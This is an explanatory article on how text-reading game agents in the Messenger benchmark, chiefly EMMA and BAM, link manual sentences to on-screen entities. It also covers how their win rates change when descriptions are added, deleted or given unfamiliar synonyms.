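# Robustness of game-playing agents to edits of the text they read: added descriptions, deleted sentences and unseen synonyms

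## Games that can be won only by reading the manual

A text-conditioned agent is a program that chooses actions based on a text as well as on what it observes, such as a robot that follows typed orders or a program that plays an unfamiliar board game after reading the rulebook. Researchers train the agent on one collection of texts, but people later give it their own, in which they mention irrelevant things, leave out relevant ones and use whatever words they like. Small games are useful for studying how well the agent handles such texts, because a researcher can change one sentence, keep the rest of the game the same and count the wins.

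Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent uses a rule called its policy to choose an action in its environment, and it collects numerical rewards as it acts. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). In the game described below, rewards are the only training signal, so nobody shows the agent good moves or tells it what words mean.

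### Orders and descriptions

The text that guides an agent can contain instructions or descriptions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) illustrates both with one platform game. "Go down the ladder and walk right immediately" is an instruction because it specifies the actions. A note that a key opens the door of its own colour describes how the world works, and the player still has to decide what to do. From here on, "manual" means a text of descriptions that the agent receives at the start of a game.

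Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compared when instructions and descriptions are more useful. In their simulation, a knowledgeable speaker helps a listener choose between mushrooms, either by naming the one to pick (an instruction) or by stating what a feature is worth (a description, such as "blue is worth minus two"). Instructions did better when the listener faced only the present choice, reaching the highest possible average reward of 1.75. Descriptions did better when the listener had to go on choosing alone, because a fact about blue mushrooms holds in every patch, while an instruction to pick the spotted red mushroom is useless in a patch without one.

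If someone deletes "turn left" from a list of directions, the step is gone, but a good enough reasoner may be able to work out a fact deleted from a manual by using the remaining descriptions. So a test that edits a manual can measure inference as well as reading.

It is hard to be sure that an agent reads at all. Luketina and colleagues class descriptive text as an aid that can speed up learning but that the task doesn't strictly require, so an agent can often do without it. *RTFM (2019)*, an earlier grid game about fighting monsters, changed the rules in every episode so that an agent could not memorise a few sets of rules and skip the document. Messenger goes further in the same direction.

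### The rules of Messenger

*Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) introduced Messenger, a courier game on a 10 by 10 grid. On each turn the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. It shares the grid with a few objects, called entities, drawn from a set of twelve: bird, dog, fish, scientist, queen, thief, airplane, robot, ship, mage, sword and orb. In each game, every entity has a role (enemy, message or goal) and a way of moving (chasing the agent, fleeing from it or standing still).

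The agent has to fetch the message and take it to the goal without touching an enemy. It interacts with an entity by entering the same cell. Picking up the message earns 0.5 and delivering it earns 1. Touching an enemy, or reaching the goal without the message, ends the game with a reward of −1, and in training the agent also received −1 when it ran out of time. (The released code is slightly looser than this: Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, found that the agent can sometimes collide with an entity in a different cell.)

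Messenger's grid shows each entity as an arbitrary symbol without a name, so the agent must learn through play which symbol goes with "plane". This learned link between words and entities is the agent's grounding. In *RTFM*, the grid itself contained words, so "goblin" in the document already matched "goblin" on the map.

Messenger comes in three stages of increasing difficulty. The table gives their main features and, for comparison, win rates from Hanjie and colleagues for an agent that moves at random and for expert human players.

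| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities on the grid | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Descriptions in the manual | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Do entities move? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Step limit | 4 | 64 | 128 |
| Random win rate | 7.8% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Expert human win rate | 98% | 98% | 84% |

S1 is a very simple game. The three entities stand two cells away from the agent, which starts with the message in a fifth of episodes. The agent wins by touching the goal if it started with the message, and by touching the message if it didn't.

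In S2 the agent always starts empty-handed and must complete both parts of the errand. Moving entities travel at half the agent's speed. Every S2 training game has one chaser, one fleer and one entity that stands still, whereas the test games allow any combination, such as three chasers. That change alone can lower the win rate sharply. Nguyen and Lee's agent won 96.6% of unseen games when the mix of movements matched training, but 51.6% of the S2 test games, where it need not match. The win rate on the S2 test therefore depends on how well an agent handles unfamiliar combinations of movement as well as how well it reads.

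S3 adds two enemies that look exactly like the message and the goal, so an agent can tell them apart only by their movement. The sixth description is a decoy that uses the enemy's name but gives the wrong movement and the role of message or goal. S3 remains hard, and in 2025 Nguyen and Lee's agent won about 35% of its test games. Hanjie and colleagues' agents did so badly on S3 that the three edits were worth trying only on an easier stage, so they used the S2 test games.

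### Two games that look the same

Here is a manual for an S2 game, made up for illustration in the style of the real ones:

1. The ship coming toward you is a dangerous enemy.
2. The thief running away from you has the secret message.
3. The queen does not move, and she is the vital goal.

In one game, the thief has the message, the queen is the goal and the ship is the enemy, so the agent should catch the thief, then go to the queen, and avoid the ship. A second game has the same three symbols in the same cells, moving in the same way, but the manual assigns different roles: the ship has the message, the thief is the goal and the queen is the enemy. An agent that still goes to the thief first reaches the goal without the message and loses. Because the grids are identical, the agent can tell the two games apart only by reading the manual.

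Three roles can be assigned to three entities in six ways, and any fixed plan of the form "visit this one, then that one" succeeds under exactly one of them. If all six assignments are equally common, an agent that moves flawlessly but never reads the text can expect to win at most one S2 game in six, or about 17%. The random agent wins only 2.1% because it mostly wanders. Its score is a poor baseline for judging comprehension because an agent could win five times as often without reading anything.

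The human experts played on a screen that showed each entity as the first two letters of its name, so unlike the agents, they did not have to learn the meaning of arbitrary symbols from rewards. Their 98% on S2 therefore measures how hard the game is for someone who already knows the symbols, not how quickly a person would learn them. Their 84% on S3 suggests that this stage is tricky even with the symbols explained.

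### The text and the split

Hanjie and colleagues collected the descriptions in two rounds from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In the first round, workers paraphrased sentences while keeping certain words, which were then replaced with blanks for the entity, its role and an adjective. This produced 82 templates. With three options for each blank, each template can describe a given entity in a given role in 27 ways, for a total of 2,214. In the second round, workers freely rewrote filled-in templates, producing 5,316 distinct descriptions.

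The free rewriting made the language fairly messy. The airplane is called a "jet", "aircraft", "airliner" or "flying machine", which is easy to confuse with "winged creature", a term for the bird. Some descriptions are two sentences long. The researchers corrected typos in the templates but left them in the free-form text, where one worker wrote "plan" instead of "plane" when describing a fleeing airplane. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Messenger-EMMA* (2021), a copy of the notes that accompany the game's code, a description occasionally contains no useful information, though a player can usually deduce the right move from the rest of the manual. So the training text already contained a few irregularities of the kind that the edits introduce.

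The researchers used 44 games for training, 32 for validation (choosing which saved version of an agent to keep) and 32 for testing. They also split the descriptions into 2,863 for training, 1,227 for validation and 1,226 for testing. An agent therefore reads new sentences at test time even when the text is unedited.

Hanjie and colleagues also held back some pairings of entity and role. If the dog is the goal in a test game, it was never the goal in a training game, and the same applies to the message. They state this rule for messages and goals only, but *SILG* (Zhong, Hanjie and colleagues, 2021), a later collection of such games, describes it as covering all roles. The test is deliberately harsh. An agent that has memorised which entities tend to be goals will be misled, because the entity it must reach was never the goal in training.

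Forty of the 44 training games use different combinations of the scientist, queen, thief, airplane, robot and ship. The other four always use a complete trio, either the bird, dog and fish or the mage, sword and orb. In the mixed games, an agent could in principle learn what "ship" refers to by noticing which symbol is always present when the word is. It can't learn the trio names this way, because all three names always appear with all three symbols. Instead, it has to touch something, see what reward follows and infer the name from that. To give agents enough practice at this, the researchers drew a quarter of training episodes from the four trio games.

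### The three edits

Each edit changes the manual after training has finished, and the agent learns nothing further. The edited manual still contains enough information to win, so a perfect reader, one who understands English, knows the rules and knows which symbol is which, should win about as often after any of the three edits as before. A substantial fall in an agent's win rate is therefore due to the agent.

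**Append** adds a description of an entity that is not in the game. The example manual might gain a fourth line:

4. The orb that stays in one place is the crucial target.

There is no orb on the grid, so a perfect reader can safely ignore the line. This is harder for an agent, because the manual now seems to offer two goals, and every S2 manual in training had exactly one description per entity. The decoy description in S3 is harder still to dismiss, because it names something that is on the grid.

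**Delete** removes one description at random. If it removes line 2, the text still identifies the ship as the enemy and the queen as the goal, but it no longer gives the thief's role or movement. A perfect reader can infer that the thief has the message, because an S2 game always has one entity of each role (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Language-Guided World Models*). A player can see how the thief moves by watching for a few turns.

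The manual never states the one-of-each rule, so an agent would have to learn it from the training games. A player could even manage without the rule by assuming that the game is winnable. With line 2 gone, only the thief could be carrying the message. With line 3 gone, the player gets the message from the thief and can only take it to the queen. With line 1 gone, the manual still gives the full route from thief to queen, and avoiding the ship is merely prudent. Delete therefore requires a little reasoning by elimination. A typo like "plan" is milder because the damaged sentence still contains the role, and the reader only has to work out whose it is.

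**Synonyms** replaces the entity names with names that no training manual contained. If "schooner", "pickpocket" and "empress" were all new to the agent, the edited manual could be:

1. The schooner coming toward you is a dangerous enemy.
2. The pickpocket running away from you has the secret message.
3. The empress does not move, and she is the vital goal.

A reader who already knows the new names is not hindered by them. An agent that learned its whole vocabulary from the training manuals would have a much harder time, though it could still recognise "running away" and look for the entity that runs away. That only works when the three entities move in different ways, and in the S2 test games they may not. In the test, Hanjie and colleagues also put the new names into templated sentences instead of the workers' free-form ones, so the style of the sentences changed along with the names.

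## How each agent links a sentence to an object

Editing a manual can cause an agent to link a description to the wrong entity, or to link it to the right entity but use the description incorrectly when choosing its next move. Telling these errors apart requires knowing how the agent links descriptions to entities.

Hanjie and colleagues compared six agents on the game Messenger. They designed EMMA (Entity Mapper with Multi-modal Attention) for this game, and it learns from rewards which description belongs to which symbol. BAM (Bayesian Attention Module) learns the same link by counting how often words and symbols appear together. Only EMMA and BAM later played with edited manuals. The other four agents (Mean-BOS, G-ID, txt2π and O-Map) are comparisons, ranging from one that gets no text to one that is given the correct link between every description and its entity.

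### EMMA

EMMA first passes each description through BERT, a language model that Google trained on a large body of ordinary text. BERT splits the description into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A token's vector also depends on the words around it. BERT is a frozen encoder, meaning that it does not change while the agent learns to play. EMMA learns only how to use the vectors BERT produces.

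From these token vectors, EMMA computes two summaries of each description. The key is for working out which entity the description is about. The value carries the description's content to the part of the agent that chooses moves. For a description $z$ with $n$ tokens, the key is

$$k_z = W_k\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i t_i + b_k, \qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(u_k\cdot t_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(u_k\cdot t_j)}$$

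Here $t_i$ is BERT's vector for token $i$, and $u_k$ is a learned vector that scores each token. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The softmax on the right turns the scores into positive weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one. The model uses these weights to average the token vectors, then uses the learned matrix $W_k$ and vector $b_k$ to convert the average into the key, a list of $d$ numbers. Hanjie and colleagues set $d$ to 256.

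The value has the same form with its own learned parts:

$$v_z = W_v\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i t_i + b_v, \qquad \beta_i=\frac{\exp(u_v\cdot t_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(u_v\cdot t_j)}$$

Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are separate, the key can depend mostly on the name in a description ("thief") while the value depends mostly on the role ("secret message"). EMMA can learn this sensible division through training, without it being specified in advance.

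On the side of the grid, each entity symbol $e$ has a learned vector $q_e$ of the same length, called its query. EMMA compares the query with the key of every description in the manual, turns the comparisons into weights, and mixes the values accordingly. With $m$ descriptions, the weight of description $j$ for entity $e$ and the resulting mixture are

$$\gamma_{e,j}=\frac{\exp(q_e\cdot k_{z_j}/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l=1}^{m}\exp(q_e\cdot k_{z_l}/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad x_e=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\gamma_{e,j}\,v_{z_j}$$

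In this attention step, dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, which is 16, stops them from becoming large merely because the vectors have many dimensions. Very large scores would put nearly all the weight on one description before the agent had learned anything.

This example uses the manual from the previous section, in which the ship is the enemy, the thief has the message and the queen is the goal. The table uses invented scores to show how the weights for the thief's symbol are calculated.

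| Description | $q\cdot k$ | Divided by 16 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship, enemy | 16 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.042 |
| Thief, message | 64 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.844 |
| Queen, goal | 32 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.114 |

Each weight is the exponential divided by the total, 64.71. If a value had only three numbers, standing for enemy, message and goal, the ship's description would have the value (1, 0, 0), the thief's (0, 1, 0) and the queen's (0, 0, 1). The mixture for the thief would then be (0.042, 0.844, 0.114), which is mostly "message". A real value has 256 numbers without such clear meanings, but the arithmetic is the same.

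The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would leave them unchanged. A description that scores one point higher than another always gets about 2.7 times its weight, and one that scores three points higher gets about 20 times. The weights also always sum to one, so EMMA gives every entity some mix of the descriptions, even when none of them fits.

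EMMA then lays the mixtures out on a copy of the 10 by 10 grid, putting $x_e$ in the cell where entity $e$ stands. If two entities share a cell, it averages their vectors. The agent's own position gets a separate learned vector. EMMA stacks the grids from the three latest observations into one block, $X'$, so that movement is visible, and feeds it to the action network:

$$\pi(a\mid o,Z)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{Flatten}(\mathrm{Conv2D}(X')))\big)$$

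The left side is the probability of action $a$ given the observations $o$ and the manual $Z$. Conv2D is a convolution, which scans the grid for local patterns such as an enemy in the next cell. Flatten turns the convolution's output into one list, and FFN is a feed-forward network that scores each of the five moves. The softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

In this design, the action network never receives the symbol, only text-derived vectors and their positions. What the agent learns about fetching a message from a thief can therefore carry over to fetching one from a dog, although the value may still contain some information about the name.

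The query also depends only on the symbol, so the thief has the same query whether it is running away or standing still. EMMA can compare the movement described in the text with the movement on the grid only later, in the action network. In S3, the hardest stage, the message and one of the enemies share a symbol, so both get exactly the same mixture and the action network has to tell them apart by how they move. Nguyen and Lee's later agent also includes each entity's movement in the query.

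### How rewards teach the link

EMMA starts with random queries and random scoring vectors, so at first an entity's weights are unrelated to which description is about it. Suppose the agent happens to walk into the thief in a game where the thief has the message, and earns 0.5. Training then adjusts all the learned numbers to make this move more likely when the same manual and grid come up again. One helpful adjustment is to put more weight on the message description in the thief's mixture. In another game the thief is the enemy and the agent loses by touching it, so the helpful adjustment is to put more weight on the enemy description.

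Those descriptions all name a thief, so over many games the thief's query comes to match the keys of descriptions that mention one. Training can produce this match because every step from the query to the action probabilities is smooth. A small change in a weight produces a small change in the chance of each move, so training can calculate whether to raise or lower each weight.

Learning what a word refers to from rewards is slow and indirect. The agent has to move well enough to touch objects before it can learn their names, and it has to know what "enemy" means before an enemy's name is useful. It has to learn all of this at once, and it receives rewards only when something happens in the game.

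### BAM

BAM gets its links without using rewards. It goes through the training games and counts how often each word appears in the manual when each symbol is on the grid. Let $C(t,e)$ be that count for word $t$ and entity $e$. The estimated probability of meeting the word in a game with that entity is then its share of all the words counted with that entity:

$$P(t\mid e)=\frac{C(t,e)}{\sum_{t'}C(t',e)}$$

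To place a description, BAM applies the naive Bayes rule, a standard way of classifying text. The rule multiplies the probabilities of all the words in the description and picks the entity with the largest product:

$$\hat{e}(z)=\underset{e\in E}{\arg\max}\;P(e)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid e)$$

$E$ is the set of entities in the current game, so BAM never assigns a description to something that is absent from the grid. $P(e)$ is how common the entity is overall, and it drops out if all entities are equally common. The rule is "naive" because it treats each word as independent of the others once the entity is known. This assumption is false for real sentences, but it often does little harm when the rule only has to pick the best candidate.

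Counting works well for the ship and the five other entities that appear with different entities from game to game. Suppose all combinations of three of these six are equally common, and take 1,000 games whose manuals mention a ship. The ship's symbol is on the grid in all 1,000, and the queen's is there in about 400, because two of the five other entities fill the two remaining places. The word "ship" is therefore 2.5 times as probable given the ship's symbol as given the queen's. Words such as "the" and "enemy" appear about equally often with every symbol, so they cancel out, and the name determines which symbol the sentence is linked to.

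The counts cannot distinguish the objects within a fixed trio, such as the bird, dog and fish. In 1,000 games whose manuals mention a dog, all three symbols are on the grid every time, so each word has the same count with all three. The products are therefore equal too, and the rule cannot choose between the symbols. More games would not break the tie. An agent that guessed separately for each of the three descriptions would place all of them correctly in one game out of 27.

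The counts are still enough to tell that "dog" belongs to this trio, because the word never occurs alongside the queen's symbol. In a game with a dog, a queen and a ship, BAM could easily match the dog's description to its symbol. Such games may well come up in testing, because the division between fixed trios and changing combinations applies only to the training games, according to the notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. BAM's inability to tell the members of a trio apart therefore matters only when two or more of them appear in the same game.

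Once BAM has matched a description to an entity, it puts that description's whole value in the entity's cell, where EMMA would put a mixture of values. If BAM assigns a 51% probability to a description being about the plane and 49% to its being about the ship, the plane's cell gets the whole value and the ship's gets none.

BAM also assigns each description without regard to the others, so it can assign two to the same entity. For example, a game might have a plane, a ship and a queen, and its manual might call both the plane and the ship a "craft". If that word has a slightly higher count with the plane's symbol, BAM may assign both descriptions to the plane. BAM has a rule for settling such clashes, but the rule doesn't give the ship a description. With three descriptions and three entities, every clash leaves at least one entity without a description, and BAM gives that entity a default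 vector, which contains nothing from the manual.

The two agents work in opposite directions. EMMA starts from an entity and divides a fixed amount of weight among the descriptions, so one description can influence several entities or hardly any. BAM starts from a description and must match it to an entity that is present. The difference is easy to overlook when the manual has exactly one description per entity, as every S2 manual did in training, but it matters when someone adds or removes a description.

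### The other four agents

**Mean-BOS** (short for mean bag of sentences) is EMMA without attention. It averages the values of all the descriptions and gives the result to the action network as a single vector, next to features from a grid of learned symbol vectors:

$$\bar{v}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}v_{z_j}, \qquad \pi(a\mid o,Z)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{FFN}([y;\bar{v}])\big)$$

Here $y$ stands for the grid features and the semicolon means joining two lists end to end. The trouble is that averaging tends to destroy the pairing of names with roles. Suppose a value were simply a vector for the name plus a vector for the role. The example manual would then have the average

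$$\tfrac{1}{3}(\text{ship}+\text{thief}+\text{queen}+\text{enemy}+\text{message}+\text{goal})$$

and so would any manual that gives the same three entities different roles, even though the agent then needs a different route. BERT's vectors depend on context, so real values are not plain sums of this kind and a trace of the pairing may survive, but the agent would have to dig it out of one blurred vector.

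**G-ID** reads no text. It receives a learned vector for the game's ID number in place of the averaged text. It can memorise what to do in game 17 of the training set, but a new game's number gives it no useful information. It serves to show how well an agent can do on Messenger without a manual.

**txt2π** is the agent that *RTFM* introduced together with its own game. Hanjie and colleagues gave it the Messenger manual as one continuous string, with no division into descriptions. Its central part is a layer in which text and grid modify each other:

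$$V=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((1+g)*\mathrm{Conv}(X)+h\big)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big((1+G)*(Wx+b)+H\big)$$

$X$ holds the features of the grid, and $x$ is a single vector that summarises the text. $g$ and $h$ are computed from the text, and they rescale and shift the grid features by the same amounts in every cell. $G$ and $H$ are computed from the grid, and they rescale and shift the text features by amounts that vary from cell to cell. $W$ and $b$ are learned, the asterisk means multiplying matching numbers, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The agent stacks several such layers, and before each one it uses attention to pick out the words of the document that match the grid features computed so far.

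On the simplest version of the game in *RTFM*, txt2π won 83% of games with rules it had not seen in training. An agent in which only the text modified the grid won 49%, as did a version of txt2π with the grid's influence on the text features removed. Letting the text and the grid influence each other therefore clearly helped. But the map in that game, unlike Messenger's, already contains the objects' names.

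**O-Map** (short for oracle map) receives the correct link between each description and its entity, and puts the description's value in the right cell. It is modeled on an agent that Narasimhan, Barzilay and Jaakkola described in *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They showed workers videos of several small games and asked them to describe particular objects, so every description was already linked to its object. For each object, their agent joined a learned vector for the symbol to a vector for the text, which was all zeros if the object had no description.

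Narasimhan and colleagues wanted an agent that would use the text without relying on it completely. After training on one game, their agent used descriptions to learn another, *Freeway*, and its average reward during learning was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a similar agent without descriptions. This shows that text can help a great deal once someone has linked each description to its object. O-Map also needs these links supplied, so it serves more as a reference point for EMMA than as a competitor.

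### Win rates with the original manual

These are the win rates that Hanjie and colleagues found on the S2 test games before any edit:

| Agent | How text reaches an entity | S2 test win rate |
|---|---|---|
| txt2π | One string, combined with the whole grid | 0.3% |
| Mean-BOS | One average for the whole game | 4.7% |
| G-ID | No text | 5.2% |
| BAM | Word counts, one entity per description | 41% |
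| EMMA | Learned weights over the descriptions | 85% |
| O-Map | Correct link supplied | 87% |

An agent that moved perfectly without reading could expect to score about 17%. BAM does much better than that, so it must be using the text. Mean-BOS and G-ID do much worse than 17%. This may be partly because they play badly, but an agent also scores lower on this test if it relies on the roles it remembers from training.

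Oddly, txt2π scored even lower than the random agent's 2.1%. An agent with a fixed habit can do worse than one that moves at random. For instance, an agent that had learned to avoid everything would almost never deliver a message. Whatever the cause, txt2π's success on its own game did not carry over to a grid of arbitrary symbols.

With the original manual, EMMA comes within two points of O-Map, which has every link correct and still loses 13% of games. Perfect links would therefore barely improve EMMA's results. Most of its remaining losses must have another cause, such as poor handling of unfamiliar movements.

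EMMA won 88% of the training games in S1, 95% in S2 and 22% in S3. Its win rate dropped ten points on the S2 test games. In S3 it dropped from 22% to 10%, but EMMA had never learned to play the S3 training games properly.

EMMA's 85% also depends on how Hanjie and colleagues trained it. They used a curriculum, in which an agent starts each stage with what it learned in the easier one before. *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trains EMMA on S2 from scratch, as a baseline for its own agent. EMMA did just as well on the training games, winning 96%, but won only 45% of the test games, with a standard deviation of 12 points across five seeds (independent training runs). That is about the same as BAM's win rate in the table above.

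One possible explanation is that nothing moves in S1, so an agent that begins there has to link descriptions to symbols by name. An agent that begins with S2 always sees one chaser, one fleer and one entity that stands still, so it might learn to rely on "the one that runs away" and then fail in test games where all three run away. As far as these papers show, nobody has checked this, but it would matter for the edits because two copies of EMMA with the same training score could be relying on different parts of the sentence.

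Nguyen and Lee's comparison lists 88%, 95% and 22% as test results for EMMA with a curriculum, but those figures match its original win rates on the training games. Hanjie and colleagues also changed the S2 test after posting the first version of their paper in January 2021. According to the code notes, they added more combinations of movement to the test games that June, so test results from before and after the change are not comparable. The figures in the table are from the later version.

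### Why only two agents faced the edits

Hanjie and colleagues tested the edits only on EMMA and BAM and did not explain why. For most of the other agents, the reason is easy to guess. G-ID has no manual to edit. Mean-BOS wins fewer than one game in twenty, so even the worst edit could lower its win rate by less than five percentage points. The txt2π agent wins only 0.3% of its games, so no edit could make a visible difference.

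O-Map scored 87%, which left plenty of room for a drop, and its results on the edited text would have helped to separate the two kinds of damage described at the start of this section. If an edit hurts EMMA but not O-Map, the problem is in EMMA's links. If both fall equally, the problem is probably in the values or the action network rather than the links.

This test would be more useful for some edits than for others. Append adds a description of something that is not in the game, so O-Map has no cell to put it in. If O-Map still receives the correct links, it should play exactly as before, so the result is predictable without running the test.

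Under Delete, O-Map would have no text for one entity and would need a stand-in for the missing value, such as the zeros that Narasimhan and colleagues used. EMMA instead uses a mixture of descriptions of other things. Comparing the two would show whether it is worse to have no information about an entity or the wrong information. The comparison would be imperfect, because O-Map would not have been trained on missing descriptions unless someone had added them.

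The gap in the evidence is largest for Synonyms. New names change BERT's vectors, which are used to compute both the keys and the values. Suppose EMMA's performance fell by 20 points when "thief" became "pickpocket". EMMA might have failed to link the new word to the thief's symbol, or it might have linked them correctly but then acted badly because the resulting value was unlike any in its training. O-Map would make every link correctly but still receive the unfamiliar values, so its drop in performance would measure only the second problem. BAM cannot replace O-Map in this comparison because its links also depend on the words.

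## Adding a description of something that is not in the game

In the Append test, Hanjie and colleagues added to each manual one description of an entity that was not on the grid. On the S2 test games, EMMA's win rate fell from 85% to 78% and BAM's from 41% to 36%. Retention, the win rate after an edit divided by the unedited win rate, was 92% for EMMA and 88% for BAM. Both drops are small, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of them.

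Every S2 training manual had three descriptions for three entities, so neither agent had practised ignoring a sentence. It is therefore a little surprising that a fourth description did so little harm. Hanjie and colleagues did not measure how the extra sentence affected the links between descriptions and entities, so the explanation has to come from the agents' formulas.

### Why EMMA loses little

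EMMA runs BERT on each description separately, so adding one doesn't change the keys and values of the other three. The added description can affect an entity only by taking some of the attention weight from the others, because the weights must still sum to one.

The size of that share depends on the scores. Suppose that, for some entity, the right description scores $g$ points higher than each of the wrong ones (after the division by 16), and that the extra description scores as low as the other wrong ones. With $m$ descriptions in the manual, the right one gets the weight

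$$w_m(g)=\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+m-1}$$

The table shows this weight before and after the manual grows from three descriptions to four.

| Score gap $g$ | Weight with three descriptions | Weight with four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The loss peaks at about 0.10 when the gap is just under 1, and is less than 0.02 when the gap is 4 or more. An unrelated sentence therefore does little harm to an agent that has learned its links well.

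In the earlier worked example, the thief's own description had a weight of 0.844, and the mixture was (0.042, 0.844, 0.114) for enemy, message and goal. If we add "The orb that stays in one place is the crucial target", and this line scores as low for the thief as the ship's description does, the weight of the thief's own description drops to 0.810 and the mixture becomes (0.040, 0.810, 0.150), which is still mostly "message". The extra line pulls every entity slightly toward the role it mentions, which is the right direction for the queen because the queen is the goal.

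An extra description does much more damage if it scores nearly as high as the right one. If the right description had weight $w$ before the edit, and the extra one scores $h$ points lower, the new weight is

$$w'=\frac{w}{1+w\,e^{-h}}$$

If the right sentence starts with a weight of 0.91, adding a sentence that scores three points lower reduces that weight to 0.87. Adding one that scores one point lower reduces it to 0.68, and adding one that ties reduces it to 0.48. It would take twenty unrelated sentences, each scoring three points lower, to do about as much damage as one sentence that fits the entity as well as the right one. So how closely the extra text resembles the real text should matter far more than its length.

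Messenger's vocabulary allows some such resemblances. For example, a sentence about an absent "winged creature" might take a good deal of weight from one about a "flying machine" that is in the game. Training also left some scores to chance. No training manual mentioned both a thief and an orb, so training never directly rewarded EMMA for giving little weight to the orb's sentence when interpreting the thief's symbol. EMMA's seven lost points may come mostly from a few easily confused pairs, not from slight dilution across all of them. Anyone with a trained copy of EMMA could check this by grouping the lost games according to the entity the extra sentence described.

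### BAM has to put the sentence somewhere

BAM matches each description to the most probable entity on the grid, so it cannot ignore a sentence about an orb and must assign it to the ship, the thief or the queen. If BAM has matched the other three descriptions correctly, that entity already has one, and BAM's rule for clashes determines which of the two it uses. If the orb's sentence replaces the thief's, the thief's cell receives the whole value for "goal" and nothing about the message. EMMA's mixture would shift a little, whereas BAM's link is either unchanged or completely wrong.

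BAM can't use the name "orb" to place the sentence, because in training the word never appeared in a game with a ship, a thief or a queen. The sentence's other words appear about equally often with every symbol, so the placement depends on small chance differences in the counts. About one time in three, the sentence would be matched by chance with the entity whose role it states, and displacement would then do little harm.

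BAM lost only five points, which suggests that it usually keeps the right description when the added one conflicts with it. The counts make this plausible if the rule keeps the more probable match. In the earlier example, the word "ship" was 2.5 times as probable with the ship's symbol as with the queen's or the thief's. BAM would then give the ship's description a probability of $1/(1+0.4+0.4)$, or about 0.56, of being about the ship. The orb's sentence would get only about 0.33 for each of the three entities, so BAM would keep the ship's own description. In a game with the bird, the dog and the fish, the game's own three descriptions also get about 0.33 each, so an extra sentence would be as probable a match as they are, but BAM seldom gets all the links right in those games even without an extra sentence.

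These figures for BAM, like the weights for EMMA, are calculated from the formulas under simple assumptions. They show that a small loss should be expected, but not that it arose in exactly this way.

### When the extra description names something on the grid

Unlike the orb's sentence, the decoy description in S3 names something that the player can see. Nguyen and Lee give an example of an S3 manual, which has these six descriptions:

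| Name in the manual | Movement | Role | On the grid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | Approaching | Enemy | Yes |
| Boat | Going away | Goal | No |
| Plane | Fleeing | Message | Yes |
| Airplane | Chasing | Enemy | Yes |
| Researcher | Standing still | Goal | Yes |
| Researcher | Approaching | Enemy | Yes |

"Ferry" and "boat" are both names for the ship, and the grid has only one ship, so the names alone don't show whether it is the enemy or the goal. The player has to watch how it moves. If it comes closer, it is the enemy, and the sentence about the boat describes nothing in the game. A player who believes that sentence and takes the message to the ship loses.

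EMMA is poorly suited to solving this because its query for the ship is the same whichever way the ship moves. Suppose that any description naming the ship scores three points above the others. With only the five true descriptions in the manual, the ferry's would get a weight of 0.83. Adding an unrelated sentence would lower this to 0.80, but adding the boat's sentence would lower it to 0.45 if it scored the same as the ferry's. Widening the score gap would not help, because the ferry's weight could never exceed one half with the boat's sentence present, although it would approach one if the added sentence were unrelated.

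Even without the extra description of the boat, the action network would have to use movement to tell the two planes apart, and likewise the two researchers. Only the ship's role could be identified from its name. With the boat's description added, the name is no longer enough, so the network has to infer every role from movement.

Hanjie and colleagues found that EMMA won 10% of the S3 test games, while O-Map, which receives the correct links, won 80%. EMMA's drop from 85% on S2 cannot be attributed to the extra sentence, because S3 also adds the two lookalike enemies and EMMA never learned to play the stage properly, even in training. S3 also does not test how an agent copes with an edit, because the extra sentence was there throughout training.

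O-Map won 87% on S2, so the more crowded grid and the additional enemies lower the win rate of an agent with perfect links by only about seven points. Most of EMMA's trouble must therefore come from linking descriptions to entities. But Peng and colleagues describe S3 as adding decoy entities and irrelevant descriptions together, and both make linking harder. Separating their effects would require a version of S3 with the same five entities and no sixth sentence, and none of these papers reports one.

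Two later agents did better on S3 by addressing different parts of the problem. Peng and colleagues trained their agent with two penalties on its internal summary of each entity, one for revealing which entity it is and one for carrying more of the text than the task needs. Their agent won 32% of the S3 test games, against 10% for a copy of EMMA that they also trained from scratch. Without the penalties, it did about as well as earlier agents. The second penalty targets irrelevant text, but the main comparison removes both penalties together, so it doesn't isolate the second one's effect.

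Nguyen and Lee gave the attention step the information that EMMA's lacks. At each time step $t$, their agent computes a number for the movement of entity $i$:

$$D_i^t=\frac{p_i^t-p_a^t}{\lVert p_i^t-p_a^t\rVert}\cdot\frac{p_i^t-p_i^{t-1}}{\lVert p_i^t-p_i^{t-1}\rVert}$$

Here $p_i^t$ is the entity's position and $p_a^t$ is the agent's. The first factor points from the agent to the entity, and the second points in the direction the entity just moved. The result is $1$ if the entity moves straight away from the agent and $-1$ if it moves straight toward the agent. The history of these numbers goes into the query, so a ship that keeps coming closer can match "approaching" better than "going away". A person would use the same evidence, but the agent still won only about 35% of the test games.

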